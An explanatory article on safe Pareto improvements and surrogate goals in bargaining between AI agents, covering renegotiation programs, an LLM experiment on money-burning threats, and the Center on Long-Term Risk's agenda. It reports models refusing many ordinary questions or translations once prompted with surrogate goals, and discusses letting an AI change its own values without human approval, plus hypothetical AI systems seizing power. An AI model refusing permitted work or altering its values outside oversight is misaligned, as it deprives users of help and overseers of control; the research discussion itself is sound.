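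An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known the counterpart would opt out. The agent raised its demand because it expected the SPI to make any conflict less harmful.

Participation independence is easy to justify because joining leaves a party in the same bargaining position as refusing, so joining can't hurt it. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers consider it important. Foreknowledge independence does protect against one kind of backfire, in which developers give an AI system an SPI, other systems refuse to use it, and the system makes higher demands than it would have made without the SPI.

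Kovařík's merchant can satisfy participation independence too. He orders the caravan to resist because he expects unarmed bandits, and he keeps the order in place even if they come armed. The bandits are better off by 1 for joining, as the condition requires, but worse off by 4 than if SPIs had never been an option. Only foreknowledge independence rules out the merchant's order, since he would have told the caravan to give in had he known the bandits would be armed.

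### Renegotiation programs

Participation independence is easy to satisfy if the parties commit at the same moment, without seeing each other's choices. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study this case in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each player assigns probabilities to what the other side will do and maximizes expected utility. The paper assumes only a "subjective equilibrium", in which each player's program is best given that player's beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium.

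DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, defends this choice. Predicting a Nash equilibrium usually assumes that the players know what to expect of each other, but bargainers may have reason not to find out. Suppose Bob can read Alice's program before he commits to his own. Alice may have included a clause that demands more from anyone who reads it first, because reading it suggests a willingness to adapt. Bob may therefore commit without reading it and accept the risk of conflict. He could try to predict Alice from her past behavior, but she may have changed her mind, and the earlier stakes may have been much lower.

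DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Scheduling Game, in which two people have their AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Suppose each person expects the other's assistant to ask for its owner's favorite slot but to give in to an assistant that always insists on its own owner's favorite. Each then expects to do best with an assistant that always insists, so both use one and they never meet.

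In this paper an SPI is a rule for changing programs. Whatever programs the players start from, the changed programs must leave both players at least as well off, and for some starting programs at least one player must do better. The definition no longer depends on how delegates treat isomorphic games. To build such an SPI, each player puts the program she would otherwise have used, her default program, inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

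1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both players. If the other program proposes the same one, both carry it out. Otherwise they carry out the default outcome.

If both assistants propose Slot 3 as the remedy for a failed negotiation, they meet there and each owner gets 1 instead of 0.

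If a player makes this change and the programs don't agree on a proposal, she gets what she would have got anyway, provided that the other program doesn't treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate. If they do agree, she does at least as well as before. Under that condition, the change can't lower her expected payoff, whatever probabilities she assigns to the programs the other side might submit. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent player will choose to renegotiate.

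But players who propose different outcomes gain nothing, so they again face the SPI selection problem. To address this, the paper has each program announce a set of acceptable fallbacks. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players have no reason to argue over the rule, because they can offset any change in it by changing their sets.

A program must be able to vary its set depending on the program it faces. Otherwise, adding an outcome as a precaution could leave its player worse off. Suppose the two sets would have overlapped at a lottery worth 2 to Player 1 and 0.8 to Player 2. If Player 1 has also added (1, 1), the rule may pick that instead, and she gets 1 rather than 2.

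The fallbacks a player can safely add depend on the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the Scheduling Game it is (1, 1), since a player who accepts the other's favorite slot gets 1. If the default outcome is (0, 0), Player 1 adds every outcome that gives Player 2 exactly 1 and herself between 1 and 3. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. Both additions include (1, 1), so the players are sure to share a fallback.

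These additions offer Player 2 nothing better than he could get by conceding, so he has no reason to become more stubborn to get them. A more generous offer would be risky, because if Player 1 also accepted (1.5, 2.5), Player 2 could remove her favorite outcomes from his set and hold out for that one.

Theorem 3 in the paper states that if a subjective equilibrium leaves some player below the Pareto meet minimum, both players can make these additions, and the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium. Each player then gets at least as much as they would by conceding fully.

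This floor can be low. In the Demand Game, invading an unarmed neighbor is efficient, because no other outcome gives the invader 5. The floor is therefore −5 for each country, and war, at −3, is above it. If the countries had only their armed actions, the floor would be 0 and the guarantee would rule out war.

The players also can't count on getting much more than the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this for programs that renegotiate over many rounds and improve the outcome for both sides each time. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both make tiny offers and finish barely above the floor.

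### What the players must believe

The guarantee holds only if each player is certain that the other won't punish her for the added fallbacks by withdrawing outcomes she would have preferred. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the other player has no incentive to do this, but in his agenda DiGiovanni reports a flaw in that argument, crediting Lukas Finnveden. Algorithm 2, the program behind Theorem 3, offers the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, however hard that counterpart bargains.

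In the Scheduling Game, suppose Player 2 would settle for an even lottery between Slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each player, but is tempted to hold out for Slot 2, worth 3 to him. If failure means no meeting, holding out is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. With a fallback worth 1, it needs to succeed only more than half the time. The unconditional offer therefore makes Player 2 more willing to hold out, and Player 1 can no longer be certain that it won't lose her a better deal.

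The proposed fix is to make the offer conditional. Player 1 offers the fallback only if Player 2 bargains no harder against players who offer it, so a player who becomes more aggressive because of the fallback loses it. DiGiovanni expects this to work but has not yet confirmed it formally. Theorem 3 still follows from its assumptions, but the flaw makes one of them less plausible for the program as published.

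Even with the repair, a counterpart might check only whether an agent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against those that do. The repaired program would withhold the fallback from such a counterpart, but the tougher demands could still do harm. The players must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have acted in other circumstances, which is far more than most negotiators can do. Simultaneous commitment may matter less, since DiGiovanni mentions unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to need it, though he wants to check this more carefully.

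If Bob commits without looking at Alice's program because he fears exploitation, he might also refuse every SPI offer on principle. DiGiovanni isn't convinced that this fear justifies refusing. Bob has reason to avoid a program that lowers its demands whenever the two sides clash, because Alice could exploit it by demanding more. But a renegotiation program departs from its default only if Alice makes the same demands she would have made against the default, so demanding more wouldn't trigger renegotiation. Bob would need some further reason to think that responding to this kind of offer would leave him worse off.

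### The justification gap

Oesterheld raised a different problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An SPI is at least as good as the default, but a principal has many other options, and the definition does not guarantee that u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G\*)) for another game G\* that the principals could have given their delegates.

For example, Aliceland could order Alice to demand the desert with an army whatever happens. If Bob sees the order and gives way, Aliceland gets 2 for certain, which the SPI doesn't guarantee. Aliceland has little reason to want an SPI that improves on the default if Aliceland was never going to choose the default.

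In his agenda, DiGiovanni describes one answer, which is to look for a change that improves on every starting point, so that no particular default needs defending. Renegotiation programs aim to do this. Aliceland can put its uncompromising order inside such a program. If Bob gives way, nothing changes, and if he doesn't, the two sides may find a fallback that is better than war. But each party must still want to make the change before it knows what the other will do, and that depends on the beliefs about punishment.

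One of Oesterheld's own suggestions is "decision factorization", or splitting the choice into stages. With surrogate goals, an agent first adopts the surrogate goal and only then decides whether to make other commitments. The order matters because an agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal doesn't yet care about the threats those demands will provoke. If Kovařík's merchant first came to care about unarmed attacks as much as armed ones, he would count resistance as a loss of 2 and giving in as a gain of 3. He would therefore order the caravan to give in, and he and the bandits would each get 4.

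## Can the idea be put to work in AI systems?

A merchant who minds unarmed attacks as much as armed ones has adopted a surrogate goal. SPIs grew out of this idea, which Oesterheld developed in unpublished work in 2016 at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. Tobias Baumann named the idea and published it in a 2017 blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, independently had a similar idea in an article on keeping AI designs far from outcomes worse than extinction.

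### Threatening to burn money

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. The agent may give in. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

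Bob can give his agent the extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, and have it weigh this as heavily as preventing her from spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if his agent refuses and she burns the money.

The scheme depends on Bob's agent giving in to burning threats as often as it gives in to advertising threats. Suppose Bob's exit is worth $300 to Alice, his agent gives in to 40 percent of advertising threats, and Alice always carries out a threat that fails, at a cost of $100. An advertising threat is then worth 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = $60 to her. If the agent gives in to only 30 percent of burning threats, each is worth $20, and Alice will go back to advertisements. If it gives in to 50 percent, each is worth $100, so Alice has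 more reason to make threats and Bob loses his market more often. At 40 percent, Alice does as well as before and Bob avoids the advertisements.

Alice must also believe that Bob's agent has changed. Burning money doesn't hurt Bob, so she may suspect that his agent will ignore a threat to do so. If she does, she will threaten him with advertisements instead.

Even if Alice believes the agent's new goal is genuine, she has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money over threatening to buy advertisements when both threats work equally well. Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to advertising threats, but this would also change how it treats a threatener who hasn't noticed the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda describes a small margin instead. For example, the agent could treat a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend $101 on advertisements, so Alice gets the same effect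 for a dollar less. A larger margin could compensate her for the risk that the new goal isn't genuine. Because her threats become slightly cheaper, she may demand slightly more, so the arrangement is only approximately an SPI.

A surrogate goal doesn't leave Alice worse off, whereas a commitment never to give in would. Bob also doesn't have to estimate what she would otherwise do, as he would if he paid her to leave him alone.

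### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make agents built on language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. The researchers knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals or SPIs. GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a restaurant owner has refused to pay for a listing in a fraudulent company's directory. The company threatens either to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant or to burn the sum that the rumors would have cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that the agent should ignore, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

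The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching trivial. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers wrote their instructions to counter both tendencies, so the default behavior in the experiment is partly a result of those instructions.

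They compared four methods:

- Prompting: the instructions explain surrogate goals, ask the model to adopt one, and give examples of how to recognize a surrogate threat.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers train the model further on surrogate threats paired with answers to the matching ordinary threats.
- Three-step scaffolding: a program asks the model to detect a surrogate threat, then to translate it into an ordinary one, and then to respond to the translation.
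- Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator: the steps are the same, but a model trained on pairs of threats does the translation.

The program runs each step as a separate conversation. In the last one, the model sees only an ordinary threat, with no mention of surrogate goals or burnt money. If the detection and translation are perfect, it will give in exactly as often as it would by default. If all the steps ran in a single conversation, the model might refuse more often because it would know that the threat can't hurt anyone.

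Fine-tuning worked surprisingly well, given that many of the training answers discussed the wrong threat. For example, a prompt about burnt money might be paired with an answer about damaging rumors. The researchers also trained the model on ordinary threats, to keep its responses to them unchanged, and on answers that refused pointless threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training the model on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

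To measure success, the researchers compared the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change with the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before it. They squared the difference and averaged over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability, so the two estimates would tend to differ even if the behavior were identical. If a model's true probability of giving in were 50% in both cases, the raw squared difference would average 0.025, which corresponds to a gap of about 16 points. The researchers subtract this expected noise, which is why some of their estimates are below zero.

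Fine-tuning and scaffolding both matched the default behavior far better than prompting. The researchers also checked whether the surrogate goal affected behavior where nobody was making a threat. An agent that truly hated burnt money might, for instance, campaign against artists who burn banknotes. They built 1,216 situations in which the model could prevent money from burning and recorded how much its choices changed:

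| Method | Match with default responses to threats | Change in non-threat situations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no written reasoning | Poor | Over 10% |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Poor | A bit over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Scaffolding has few side effects because the model handles a situation as usual unless the first step detects a surrogate threat. Neither scaffolding nor fine-tuning noticeably changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, and both had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting had less predictable side effects. When prompted to adopt a surrogate goal, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, mostly because it refused to answer more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. But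 GPT-4 refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements about values and personality.

Oesterheld and colleagues favor scaffolding overall, but they could not fully compare it with fine-tuning on the same model. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and it refused so many translations that the basic three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. All the models they tested were several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, which would weaken the case for the more elaborate methods.

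The experiment also didn't include a threatener in Alice's role. It shows that a model can respond to burnt money much as it responds to real harm, but not that a threatener would believe this and change her threat. Scaffolding may make her harder to convince, because only the surrounding program makes the model act as if it cared about burnt money. Once Alice has switched to burning money, Bob would gain by removing the program, since he could then refuse her without being harmed. She would need a way to check that he hasn't removed it.

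Parties to real disputes can also do more than give in or refuse. Bob might answer hostile advertisements with favorable ones of his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. An advertising campaign might also harm a third business, which burning money would not do. For such cases, the researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

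### Why the Center on Long-Term Risk works on SPIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI, especially suffering on an enormous scale. It is particularly concerned about threats because a threatener chooses to threaten whatever its target most wants to avoid. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center chose that year to focus its conceptual research on getting AI systems to use SPIs. Its *Research* page lists this as one of two main agendas, alongside experiments on how language models acquire undesirable personalities.

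DiGiovanni, who leads the work on SPIs, expects that advanced AI systems may be able to make commitments that others can check. Such commitments could help them cooperate, but could also lock them into conflict. Suppose two systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit before either learns that the demands are incompatible. Each may also be unwilling to promise to back down if demands clash, since that promise could invite higher demands.

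With an SPI, the two systems might agree to simulate a war and honor the result instead of fighting. In a grimmer example, two systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence whatever happens, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both keep their demands, but if those demands clash, each system tries to seize power without using a doomsday device. The outcome is still terrible, but it is better for both than the default.

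DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust because they leave each side's demands unchanged. Other attempts to reduce conflict might lead a system to demand more, which makes a clash more likely, or to demand less, which leaves it open to exploitation. This advantage holds only if the prospect of an SPI doesn't lead the parties to demand more.

### Keeping the option open

In the agenda, which the Center published in April 2026, DiGiovanni focuses on decisions that could rule out SPIs before anyone has tried to use them, which he calls "lock-out". He writes that early choices may leave AI systems unable to carry out an SPI or leave other parties with no reason to agree to one.

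A sensible safety rule could cause the first problem. Suppose developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then kills all humans, nobody can approve a surrogate goal, even though adopting one might still limit the damage from later threats. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult humans, and he expects it to add minimal risk. But developers would have to trust the AI to judge correctly that the change is a surrogate goal and that nobody can be consulted, and an AI with bad judgment or bad values might misuse the exception.

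The second problem is partly one of timing. If a surrogate goal works only when an agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments, a developer who waits too long may lose the chance. Surrogate goals might also make an SPI easier to verify, because other parties could check that an AI has the new goal and full control of the bargaining, instead of working out how it would have bargained in other circumstances. DiGiovanni lists this as a research question, along with when parties would want to join at all. He hopes to turn the results into a checklist of warning signs for AI systems and the people who oversee them.

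The agenda also includes tests of current models. Researchers would check whether a model endorses rash commitments, fails to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help, or misunderstands the concept when it is explained. The tests would begin with ordinary chats and then cover negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. DiGiovanni wants to look for unambiguous mistakes, because broad changes to how models bargain could do harm elsewhere. He expects such mistakes to be rare, and he is unsure how much can be learned about future models from current ones.

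The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes some early progress, including a brief report on initial tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni's guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), explains how he wants to run these tests and what he would count as a clear failure. In the agenda, he gives his informal impression that models reason poorly about SPIs even with plenty of background material, although they help with some tasks.

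He also plans a pitch to technical staff at AI companies. He would ask them to preserve the option of using SPIs where this takes little effort, not to make burdensome changes to training. A company might, for example, include good explanations of SPIs in its training data. He would also mention historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and explain where the comparison fails.

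The rest of the agenda prepares for AI systems to do more of the research. The Center is building a benchmark that tests whether models can find confused uses of SPI concepts, separate serious objections from superficial ones, and repair faulty theorems. It plans to keep the benchmark private by default, partly because training on it could improve models' general conceptual reasoning, which might also have harmful uses. The answers will be hard to check because an argument about bargaining can look convincing and still contain a subtle mistake.

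DiGiovanni thinks that an AI capable of causing a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without outside help, but he doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on. People or earlier AI systems may already have made the wrong commitments, and AI systems may become more capable in general without learning to reason carefully about unfamiliar forms of bargaining. Because so much is at stake, he argues, even a modest increase in the chance of using SPIs is worth pursuing. The strength of this argument depends on how likely early commitments are to rule out SPIs. He describes plausible ways this could happen but doesn't estimate the probability.

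About two and a half full-time researchers work on the problem, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement of its *Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program*. The program was a four-week online course in August 2026 that required five to seven hours a week, with an optional paid project afterwards. The Center also used it to look for people to hire.

In November, *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restated the Center's two aims: that the advanced AI systems it can influence use SPIs, and that the agents those systems bargain with are willing to take part. DiGiovanni expects future AI systems to be better placed than people to carry out SPIs, because they will probably be better at making commitments, so the Center's task is mainly to stop people from closing off the option first. He said expert feedback might still change his priorities for 2027.

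### Bargaining without agreeing on what is fair

SPIs are also a topic in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, where Sauerberg has been a visiting scholar. In a March 2026 talk in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* series, Sauerberg presented SPIs as an alternative to agreeing on particular outcomes.

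Classic bargaining theory offers rules for choosing a fair outcome, but the rules can conflict. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units of computing power, the second can use at most 50, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first receives about 67 and the second about 33. If each system insists on the rule that favors it, their demands total about 117 units. They can adopt an SPI without choosing a rule, although they may still disagree about which SPI to use.

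One commenter on the agenda expected capable agents to solve the fairness problem without SPIs. If the other side demands 60 percent, an agent that considers an even split fair could accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The other side would then get just under 50 percent on average, so it would do better to ask for half. DiGiovanni replied that this works only if the other side knows about the policy before it commits. If it expected a softer opponent, it may already have committed to a threat.

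Kovařík, who raised the main objection to SPIs with his merchant example, also asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help if most of the research agenda succeeded. He had often thought about working on SPIs but had never found a good enough way to make progress, and he hoped such examples would make the research easier. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios matter but wasn't sure what kind Kovařík had in mind, and asked for an example. Kovařík gave an invented one from outside the subject and suggested that SPI research needed something similar.
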